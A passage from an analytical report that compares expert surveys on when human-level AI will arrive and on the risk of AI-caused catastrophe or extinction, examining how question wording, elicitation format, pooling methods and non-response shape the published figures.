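An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able, or nearly able, to take over every occupation. Yet the FAOL date was more than sixty years later than the HLMI date in all three rounds of the survey. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they point to some differences between the questions.

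Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so respondents could allow for wars and economic collapse when answering about FAOL. This difference can't explain much of the gap between the forecasts. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years was 50%, while the median chance of FAOL within 50 years was only 10%. If the two milestones were the same event, and disruption explained the whole gap, respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent it at 80% or more. Hardly any AI researchers can think such a disruption is that likely in the next fifty years.

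The questions leading up to the forecast also differed. People in the FAOL group first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. Then they named an existing occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and estimated a date for that too. Their most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences and medicine. People who have just thought of the job they consider hardest to automate will probably give a later date than people who read "every task" with no particular example in mind.

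This probably matters, but the forecasts were already inconsistent before anyone named a last occupation. The pooled dates for surgeons and AI researchers were later than the date for HLMI, although a machine that can do every task can do everything a surgeon does. The word "task" may partly explain this. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, tasks were things like folding laundry or writing a school history essay, whereas an occupation suggests years of judgement and responsibility. Respondents in the HLMI group may have imagined a long list of small tasks and overlooked the hard ones.

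Respondents may also have thought that FAOL requires AI to be deployed across the economy. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues write that the FAOL estimate requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". The survey's instructions contradict this. Professional analysts misread the question with the definition in front of them, so a researcher filling in a form for fifteen minutes could misread it too.

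Grace and colleagues also produced a third estimate that depends on neither definition. They asked each respondent how long they had worked in their area of AI, and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL, but it only weakly supports the earlier date, because nobody knows how many areas of AI must reach human level before machines can do everything.

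AI Impacts could test the possible causes separately by giving some respondents the FAOL question without the questions about particular jobs, giving others the instruction about disruption, and asking a third group about both milestones side by side. Until someone does this, neither 2047 nor 2116 should be called the experts' forecast. Grace (2025) defends the survey's methods in *FAQ* but lists inconsistent answers first among the survey's weaknesses.

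### Asking for years or for probabilities

The form of answer varied too. Half of the respondents supplied years for three given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities form), and the other half supplied probabilities for three given periods (the fixed-years form). Each person kept the same form throughout the survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers about HLMI before any processing:

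| Form | What respondents received | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10%, 50%, 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| Fixed years | 10, 20, 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |

Respondents who were asked for probabilities at fixed years put HLMI about twice as far away as those who were asked for years at fixed probabilities. Those who supplied years gave it a 10% chance within 5 years and a 50% chance within 20. Those who supplied probabilities gave it a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40. After pooling, the 50% date was 17 years after the survey (about 2040) for the group that supplied years and 34 years after it (about 2057) for the group that supplied probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

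The fixed-years form also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, both for HLMI and for single occupations. No one has established why. Respondents may treat the periods listed as a hint about the sensible range. If the first period is ten years, a cautious person might give it a low probability and then give higher ones for the later periods.

Some respondents may also misunderstand the fixed-years question, which asks for the chance that HLMI will arrive *by* each date, and give the chance for each period between dates. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that HLMI arrives in the first ten years, a 30% chance that it arrives in the next ten, and a 50% chance that it arrives in the twenty after that. She should answer 20%, 50% and 100%. If she answers 20%, 30% and 50%, she will be recorded as giving HLMI only a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, when she is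 in fact certain that it will.

Grace and colleagues found signs of this mistake. They excluded 555 answers from 206 respondents whose probabilities fell over time, because the probability that an event has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. They also excluded answers that added up to 100% if the respondent had made that error elsewhere. But the filter would have missed respondents whose probabilities happened to rise each time, and their answers would have made the pooled date later.

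### From separate answers to one date

To pool the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's three points and then averaged the resulting probabilities for each year. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass exactly through all three points. Adamczewski found that some of the fits were poor. For example, one respondent had put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points. The pooled result hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

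The way the curves are combined can matter more. Here are three imaginary forecasters:

| | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2045 | Chance by 2060 | Year of even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 70% | 85% | 2035 |
| Ben | 30% | 50% | 60% | 2045 |
| Cleo | 0% | 0% | 5% | 2150 |
| Average | 27% | 40% | 50% | |

The median of the three dates is 2045. The average probability does not reach 50% until 2060, because Cleo's near-zero answers lower it. The mean of the three dates is about 2077. All three numbers correctly summarise the same opinions, and a newspaper could print any of them as the year in which "experts expect" human-level AI.

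The mean of the dates is useless for real surveys of this kind. Grace and colleagues recorded an answer of "never" as 100 million years. In the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer for when FAOL would have a 50% chance of having happened was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Fewer than one "never" per hundred answers is enough to produce that mean. Averaging probabilities avoids the problem, because a person who answers "never" contributes a probability of zero for each year.

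It has a different weakness at the far end of the curve. If a fifth of respondents think an event will practically never happen, the average probability can't rise above about 80%, however sure the others are. In Adamczewski's recalculation with the original method, for example, the average probability of FAOL passes 50% in 2110 but does not reach 80% until 2843. He does not explain the small difference between 2110 and the published 2116.

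### What the reanalysis changed

*Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (Weinstein-Raun, 2024) is a post announcing Adamczewski's report and its open-source code. Weinstein-Raun co-authored the original survey. His post contains no separate analysis, so the post and the report count as one reanalysis.

Adamczewski's largest change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and pool their answers with equal weight. He also used medians instead of averages.

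| | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

When Adamczewski kept HLMI and FAOL apart, his method gave nearly the same 50% dates as the original one, so the move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from including FAOL. Using medians instead of averages affects the outer columns. It brings the 20% and 80% dates closer together, which makes the group look more certain. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly for convenience, because medians of years and medians of probabilities give the same curve.

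He combined the questions because of how people use the results. He looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Readers of this literature would mostly learn that AI researchers expect human-level machines around 2047, and not that the same survey also produced a date of 2116 for FAOL.

The combined date of 2073 is arguably not a forecast of anything. If respondents had two different events in mind, it falls between them and describes neither. It also depends on the choice of equal weights. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues were already blending the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a lot. That is a fair reply to a general objection to blending. Still, giving only 2073 hides how unstable the answers are, which readers can see from 2047 and 2116 together.

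Adamczewski's other proposal, to chart the range of opinion itself, is easier to accept. Earlier charts drew a narrow band around the pooled curve to show how precisely the survey had measured the average, and readers could easily mistake that band for the range of opinion. The actual range is very wide. For full automation of tasks or occupations by 2048, a quarter of respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave a chance above 60%.

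Adamczewski found that researchers' probabilities for full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2080 or 2100 form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, and he calls opinion on FAOL "extremely polarised". Such clusters can appear even when researchers don't form two camps. If researchers' dates for FAOL were spread evenly from 2030 to 2150, and each researcher were sure of her own date to within ten years, about five in six would give a probability at or near 0% or 100% for FAOL by 2090. Asking the question in two forms also widens the spread of answers. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is closer to what most people mean by AGI, Adamczewski saw no strong division into two clusters at any date.

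Researchers also seem to underestimate how widely they differ. Fifteen percent of respondents put the chance of HLMI within 20 years at 4% or less, and another 15% put it at 75% or more. But when Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, only 10% said "a lot".

### The 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023

The pooled date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2060 in the 2022 round, after moving by only one year in the previous six years. Just over a year later, it was 2047.

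| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI 10% likely by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI 50% likely by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL 10% likely by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL 50% likely by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 13-year fall is smaller than the 17-year difference between the two forms of question, but it is better evidence of what researchers think. Both rounds used the same definitions and the same mix of question forms, so any bias from these should be about equal in each. A survey can therefore reliably show that opinion has moved even if it is a poor guide to the right date.

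Chance is an unlikely explanation for the shorter forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds using respondents who gave years, excluding the most extreme answers at each end. The average wait for HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a margin of error from 7.6 to 17.4 years. The larger mailing list doesn't explain the change either. The team added four publication venues to the original two in 2023, but the HLMI dates given by researchers from the original and added venues differed by only about three months.

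The obvious cause of the shift is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between the two surveys. Yet forecasts for particular tasks moved surprisingly little. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. The forecast date for automating truck drivers hardly changed, while the expected wait for AI researchers to be automated shortened by about 22 years. These releases seem to have changed respondents' general sense of how fast AI is moving more than their view of any one ability, and forecasts about the distant future have the most room to move when that general sense changes.

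The wait fell by about 35% for both HLMI (from 37 years to 24) and FAOL (from 142 to 93), although the 48-year fall for FAOL is larger in absolute terms. The 2022 FAOL figure is also based on only 202 answers and is much later than the 2016 figure, so part of the later drop may have occurred because the 2022 result was unusually high.

The 2023 answers are now three years old, so newer figures from the same survey would be useful. AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described its results as "coming soon", and AI Impacts does not seem to have published them since. Other surveys are hard to use as substitutes. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) mentions a 2019 follow-up by another team, but that team reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so its results are not directly comparable with the rest of the series.

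### The LEAP panel's dates in 2026

The most recent large set of expert dates for AGI comes from the eighth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey. This wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked how likely it is that more than half of the panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this will happen if it does. It defined AGI as a system on sale that beats 90th-percentile professionals at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the human cost.

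The median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel will agree on this before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

The date of 2050 leaves out the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century. To put it back, multiply each conditional probability by 0.8:

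| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Taken together, the experts' answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057, so a headline saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be about seven years too early. These figures are approximate because they come from combining the medians of separate answers and assuming that the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065.

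LEAP's 2050 and the 2047 for HLMI are not directly comparable, because only LEAP's date is conditional on the event happening this century. Comparing them without adjustment would make it look as if experts had barely changed their minds in two and a half years. In Adamczewski's recalculation, the chance of HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, so it is a little under 80% by 2100. Applying LEAP's condition to HLMI means finding the year in which the average curve passes half of that, about 40%, which is in the early 2040s. The LEAP experts' date is almost a decade later.

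That is surprising, because LEAP's standard looks easier to meet. It leaves out physical work, lets the system fail at a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost more than a person, whereas HLMI must do everything more cheaply than people. But other parts of the LEAP question make its standard harder to meet. The system must be on sale, while HLMI need only be feasible, and most of a panel that includes sceptics must agree that it qualifies. LEAP's forecasters also include economists and policy specialists, whose views may differ from those of machine learning researchers. If LEAP were compared with FAOL instead of HLMI, its forecasts would look far earlier than those of the researchers surveyed in 2023. The comparison therefore can't show whether expert opinion has moved since then.

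The Institute's article does not define AGI quite consistently. In a footnote, the system must outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a much higher bar than the 90th percentile.

The date of the survey matters too, even over a few weeks. The Institute also asked panellists about a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. When the wave opened, the best system could complete tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, with 80% reliability. Three days before the wave closed, METR raised this figure to just over three hours, so panellists who answered late had different evidence from those who answered early. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the next wave, which asked about catastrophes, cybercrime and the erosion of democracy, so the spring figures remain the panel's latest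 dates for AGI.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team without any AI. The predicted date is 23 years before LEAP's 2050, but not all of that gap reflects disagreement. The milestone concerns one occupation, and the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The forecast was also made six months later, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate. Before that estimate, even the most bullish member of the group had given the milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

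Forecasters still disagree about when AI research will be automated. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected it to be among the last occupations automated, later even than surgery, while Lifland and colleagues expect its automation to come early and speed up everything that follows.

### What must match before two dates can be compared

Apart from who answered, five features of a forecast can move its date.

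| What must match | AI Impacts, 2023 | LEAP, 2026 | Size of the effect, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Every task (HLMI) or every occupation (FAOL), physical work included | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 69 years between HLMI and FAOL, though the order of questions may account for part of it |
| Condition | No major disruption to science (HLMI only) | Most panellists agree before 2100 that AGI exists | About 7 years for LEAP's experts |
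| Elicitation | Half gave years, half gave probabilities | A probability, then years | 17 years for HLMI |
| Pooling | Average of probabilities | Median | Small for the 50% date, large for the 80% date |
| Date of survey | October 2023 | April to May 2026 | 13 years for HLMI between 2022 and 2023 |

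## Comparing answers about catastrophe and extinction

Surveys of AI researchers appear to contradict one another on the risk of catastrophe. In the 2022 Metasurvey, Michael and colleagues found that 36% of language researchers thought AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A year later, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Yet more than three quarters of the experts in Field's survey said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

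The same person could give a typical answer to all four questions without contradicting herself. Yet a journalist could cite one of the results to show that researchers are alarmed, and another to show that they are not.

### One researcher's answers to all four questions

Imagine a researcher called Dana, who thinks three kinds of AI disaster are possible:

- a 4% chance that AI decisions this century will cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, from which humanity eventually recovers
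- a 3% chance that AI decisions this century will lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment
- a 2% chance that AI will lead to extinction or disempowerment in some other way, for example after 2100, or because terrorists use it to design a virus

The Metasurvey's statement covers the first two, so Dana puts its chance at 7%. The AI Impacts question covers the last two, which add up to 5%.

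| Survey | Question, in brief | Published result | Dana's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasurvey | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed | Weakly agree, because 7% seems plausible to her |
| AI Impacts | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 5% |
| UCL | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk | Misinformation, because it is already happening |
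| Field | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | More than three quarters agreed | Agree, because a 5% chance of losing everything deserves some experts' attention |

Suppose Dana's colleague Eli shares all her beliefs but takes "plausible" to mean "fairly likely". He would give the same answers as Dana to the other three questions but disagree with the Metasurvey's statement. Dana would be counted among the 36% who agreed with it and Eli would not, only because they define "plausible" differently.

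The mean of 16.2% does not describe people like Dana and Eli. Since the median was 5%, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less, and that half added at most 2.5 points to the mean. The other half must therefore have averaged at least 27%. So the survey included many people far more pessimistic than Dana, and many who thought the danger was small.

### The Metasurvey's statement about nuclear-level catastrophe

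To agree with the Metasurvey's statement, a respondent need only think a catastrophe is "plausible", but it must be one "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", which rules out nearly every disaster in history.

Many respondents criticised the wording. Some thought the comparison to nuclear war was far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about the negative effects of AI. That is probably true of negative effects in general, which could include mass unemployment or the collapse of trust in news. But the figure may not underestimate belief in the catastrophe the statement described, since some people who agreed that it was "plausible" may have thought it very unlikely.

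Other respondents objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all. They attributed every such decision to the people who choose the training data, design the system, decide how to test it and put it to use. Someone with this view could expect a terrible accident involving AI and still reject the statement, because she would blame the people who deployed the system. This objection, too, suggests that the 36% leaves out some people who feared a disaster.

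The statement also covers catastrophes caused by AI that is not very capable, such as a nuclear war set off by a faulty early-warning system that mistook a flock of birds for missiles. Some of the 36% may therefore have been worried about unreliable systems rather than superhuman ones. In the Metasurvey's component analysis, believing that catastrophe was plausible contributed to a pattern that Michael and colleagues named "Deep Learning Pessimism". People with this outlook also tended to think that much NLP research was of dubious value and that research on explaining AI systems was on the wrong track. The pattern accounted for only 5.2% of the differences between respondents, but it suggests that people can fear the technology because they have a low opinion of it.

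Women (46%) and people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53%) were more likely than average to agree with the statement. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic about dangerous technology because existing systems have harmed them disproportionately, but did not ask respondents for their reasons.

Respondents who thought an AI catastrophe plausible were often optimistic about NLP research. Michael and colleagues report that 23% of respondents agreed both that such a catastrophe was plausible and that NLP research would have a good overall effect in future. They also report that 87% expected a good overall effect and that 32% of those people thought catastrophe plausible, which implies a higher share of about 28% (0.87 × 0.32). The 23% figure is probably lower because its total includes people who did not take a side on one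 of the two statements.

Michael and colleagues suggest that such respondents may expect benefits great enough to outweigh a threat to civilisation. A simpler explanation is that someone who puts the chance of a good overall effect at 90% and the chance of catastrophe at 5% would agree with both statements without weighing one against the other. Respondents who did not expect NLP to do good were more worried, and 60% of them thought catastrophe plausible.

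The AI Impacts survey found the same mixture of hope and fear. In it, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

### Four versions of the extinction question

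Grace and colleagues asked every respondent to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). They also asked each respondent one of three direct questions about extinction, chosen at random, partly to see how much the wording affected answers.

| What respondents judged | Answers | Median | Share who gave 10% or more |
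|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| HLMI has an extremely bad outcome, assuming it exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median answer to the second version is twice as high as the median answer to the first. This is incoherent, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, and extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Naming a cause can make an event easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to an earthquake in California causing a deadly flood than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America.

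However, the effect here is much smaller than the medians suggest. People tend to give round numbers, and few choose a figure between 5% and 10%. The share giving 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%, which takes it past half and doubles the median from 5% to 10%. A four-point difference between random groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the share of respondents who gave 10% or more, as expected, but only from 47% to 41%. Most respondents who saw a substantial danger apparently either expected it within a century or paid little attention to the deadline.

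This version is also the closest to the Metasurvey's statement, which was limited to this century. If language researchers held similar views and called a catastrophe plausible when they put its chance at 10% or more, about 41% would have agreed, close to the actual 36%. This is only a rough check because the two events differ. Still, it shows that a group with the same views can produce both 36% agreement and a median of 5%.

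All three direct questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment need not involve any deaths, since people might live comfortably in a world where machines make every important decision and nobody can take back control. A respondent who gave 10% might have meant a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of such a world, but the survey results don't show how respondents divided their estimates. News reports that give 5% as the chance of *extinction* therefore go beyond what respondents said.

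Estimates for extinction alone are lower. Grace and colleagues cite a forecasting project that Ezra Karger and others ran in 2022, in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The AI experts were a small group, because the project had only 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risks combined, and the margin of error on their median ran from about 0.5% to 10%. But the superforecasters' estimate was clearly far below that of AI Impacts' respondents.

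The difference between the means, 16.2% for the first direct question and 9% for an extremely bad outcome of HLMI, is harder to explain. If only a machine as capable as HLMI could cause extinction, the second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it is conditional on such a machine existing. A few respondents may have expected a less capable AI to cause extinction, or may not have considered disempowerment extremely bad. But the answer format probably matters more. Respondents who have to divide 100% among five outcomes are reminded that the other four are possible, and they must take each point they give to extinction from those four.

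A question about extinction alone has no such check. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, who study how people judge risks, showed in 1999 that people often answer "50%" when they mean they have no idea. If one respondent in ten did this, their answers would add five percentage points to the mean but might leave the median unchanged. The median is therefore the safer summary of this survey, although it hides the answers of people who are sincerely very worried.

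Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' pooled date for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but their fear of extremely bad outcomes did not rise. The share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Questions about timelines therefore seem to be a poor substitute for questions about risk.

### What the UCL survey asked, and why

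O'Donovan and colleagues wanted to know whether the public debate about AI, which they think a few powerful voices dominate, reflects what researchers believe. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. In the summer of 2024 they emailed about 99,500 of them, chosen at random, and offered no payment. Of the 4,260 people whose answers they used, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Respondents who said where they worked named 92 countries, although the questionnaire was only in English.

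The team reused some questions from surveys of the British public so that it could compare researchers with the public. Researchers were much more positive. 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. But when both groups chose harms from a list, they agreed on the top three: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

Answers to the open-ended question about the greatest worry needed more interpretation. The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the replies into provisional categories, which the team discussed and revised before sorting the rest. Each reply could go into up to three categories.

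| Greatest worry | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues single out the 3.4% as a corrective to AI safety researchers' attention to long-term and speculative risks. But the last five categories in the table all include worries about advanced AI that gets out of control or that people are not ready for. Together they come to 12%, or less if some replies fell into more than one. No single worry was much more common than that. Some replies about malicious use may also have concerned catastrophes, because the team sorted replies by the kind of threat and not by how many people it might kill. For example, a reply about terrorists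 using AI to make a deadly virus would probably have gone into the largest category.

The team's article for the research programme Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not". The survey cannot support that answer because it asked respondents for only one worry. If asked what worries them most about their house, most homeowners would probably mention the roof, damp or the mortgage. Few would say fire, even though most are concerned enough to insure against it.

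Respondents to the AI Impacts survey rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by the share of "extreme concern" answers alone. So researchers who gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment were more concerned about misinformation than about such a catastrophe, much as the UCL results would suggest.

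Two results remain in tension. In the AI Impacts survey, 47% of respondents asked the first direct question put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. In the UCL survey, at most 12% named a danger from advanced AI as their greatest worry. If the two groups held the same views, at least three quarters of those who put the chance at 10% or more would have named something else as their greatest worry.

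Some respondents may worry more about harms they can already see than about one with no date. The groups surveyed may also have differed, since AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading conferences, while the UCL survey also included people who only apply AI in other fields. But many respondents likely gave a probability of extinction because they were asked for one, and the risk was not central to their view of AI.

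That possibility supports part of the UCL team's case against asking for probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for the probability of extinction keeps respondents from describing risk in their own terms. They also draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who proposed that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step removed. On this view, asking insiders for exact numbers makes them seem more certain than they are. The team says it valued the replies for what they showed about researchers' current perceptions of risk, not as predictions.

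An open question lets people raise problems that no survey designer thought of, but we learn less about their uncertainty from the answers than we would from a probability. Someone who answers "misinformation" might think extinction is impossible or might put its probability at 20%.

O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Their data make this doubtful, since 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Those who agreed were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). Even so, the great majority of those who agreed named some other worry.

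### Concern as a duty and concern as a forecast

The high agreement in Field's survey is easier to reconcile with the other results because the statement was about what technical researchers should do, not whether catastrophe was likely or whether respondents were worried themselves. People often want specialists to work on dangers they consider unlikely, such as a large asteroid hitting the Earth.

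Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern. In their survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, which the survey defined broadly as research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. The researchers also presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Although 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

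Many respondents who expressed this support also had a low opinion of the public debate. When asked how far people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

### The dispute over framing and funding

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the AI Impacts survey for its framing and its links to effective altruism. This movement aims to use resources where they will do the most good, and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics of the movement say this focus distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

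The objection to the framing was that merely asking researchers for the probability of human extinction promotes the idea that AI might cause it. There is good evidence that wording can affect such estimates. Karger and colleagues found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of other unlikely events and their odds. Grace and colleagues cite this result as a possible problem for their own survey, but suggest that AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are used to working with numbers.

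They also point out that respondents who had thought more about the social effects of very capable AI gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. If careless answers were inflating the results, one would expect the opposite. One table in their appendix seems to show a large gap, with 71% of those who had thought a lot giving such outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little.

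The 71% can't be right, because another table gives a median of only 5% for the people who had thought more. Two figures in the same column were probably swapped, in which case the true comparison is 41% against 34%. On the direct questions about extinction, the medians were 9% and 5%. The difference is therefore real but modest. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think more about the subject because they are already worried.

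The framing objection is strongest against the mean of 16.2%, which was much higher than the mean of 9% from the five-outcome question. It is weaker against the median, which was 5% for both questions. The five-outcome question is hard to call alarmist because it offered as many good outcomes as bad ones, yet 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance.

Grace and colleagues state that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and both have given large sums to work on existential risk from AI. Funders with that interest could influence which questions a team asks and which answers it puts in the abstract, but they have much less influence over how thousands of researchers reply. The invitation emails described the topic only as the future of AI progress, though they linked to earlier surveys where recipients could have found out more.

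Grace and colleagues also registered their analysis plan in advance and published the questionnaire and anonymised data. Adamczewski used the data to challenge their headline date for HLMI, and a critic who suspects bias in the extinction results can check them the same way. The funding is a good reason to check the results, but it does not show that they are wrong.

O'Donovan and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI Impacts' focus on existential risk, but they also refer readers to Grace's FAQ as "an interesting response" on the methods of both surveys. The UCL team has its own commitments, since it works at a centre for responsible innovation and urges policymakers to deal with risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Each team chose questions that suited its interests and put the most striking answers in its abstract.

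An experiment could settle much of the argument about framing. AI Impacts could show a random half of its respondents the odds of familiar but unlikely events before asking about extinction, as Karger and colleagues did with the public. It could also ask everyone the UCL team's open question first, to find out how many of those who put extinction at 10% or more name it as their greatest worry before the survey mentions it.

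## Who answers, and who does not

The percentages in these surveys describe only the people who answered, and most of the people the survey teams wanted to hear from did not. A survey's figure can differ from the figure for the whole group because of sampling error or non-response bias. Sampling error comes from chance, since a random draw of 300 researchers will usually contain slightly too many or too few who hold a given view. Non-response bias arises when people with one opinion are more likely to answer than people with another. A larger sample reduces sampling error but may not reduce non-response bias.

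### What 327 answers out of 6,323 can show

Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 authors in the Metasurvey's target group, and 327 of them completed the questionnaire, about 5%.

If those 327 were a random sample, the margin of error for a percentage *p* among *n* people would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*). The factor of 1.96 makes the range wide enough to include the true figure in about 95% of random samples. For the 58% who wanted AGI to be a priority:

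1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 327) ≈ 0.053

The true figure would then probably lie between 53% and 63%.

Without the assumption of randomness, the other 5,996 authors could have held any view. About 190 respondents agreed (58% of 327), which gives these limits:

- If none of the other authors agreed: 190 / 6,323 ≈ 3%
- If all of them agreed: (190 + 5,996) / 6,323 ≈ 98%

Doubling the sample to 654 would cut the margin of error from 5.3 points to 3.8, but the worst-case range would still be about 90 points wide. (These sums treat all 327 respondents as having taken a side. A few did not, so the real ranges are slightly wider.)

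The 95% who did not answer are unlikely to have all agreed or all disagreed, so it is more practical to ask how strong the bias would have to be to overturn a result. Even if the field was evenly divided on AGI, with about 3,160 authors on each side, the Metasurvey would have found 58% support had 6.0% of the supporters and 4.3% of the opponents answered. That difference in response rates is small, and people who think AGI matters have some reason to fill in a questionnaire with a section about it.

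The vote on scaling is much less sensitive to who responded. If the field were evenly divided, a result of only 17% agreement that scaling is sufficient would require 8.6% of opponents and 1.8% of supporters to have answered. Opponents would have had to be nearly five times as likely to respond, and it is hard to think of a reason why they would be.

### Whom the Metasurvey reached

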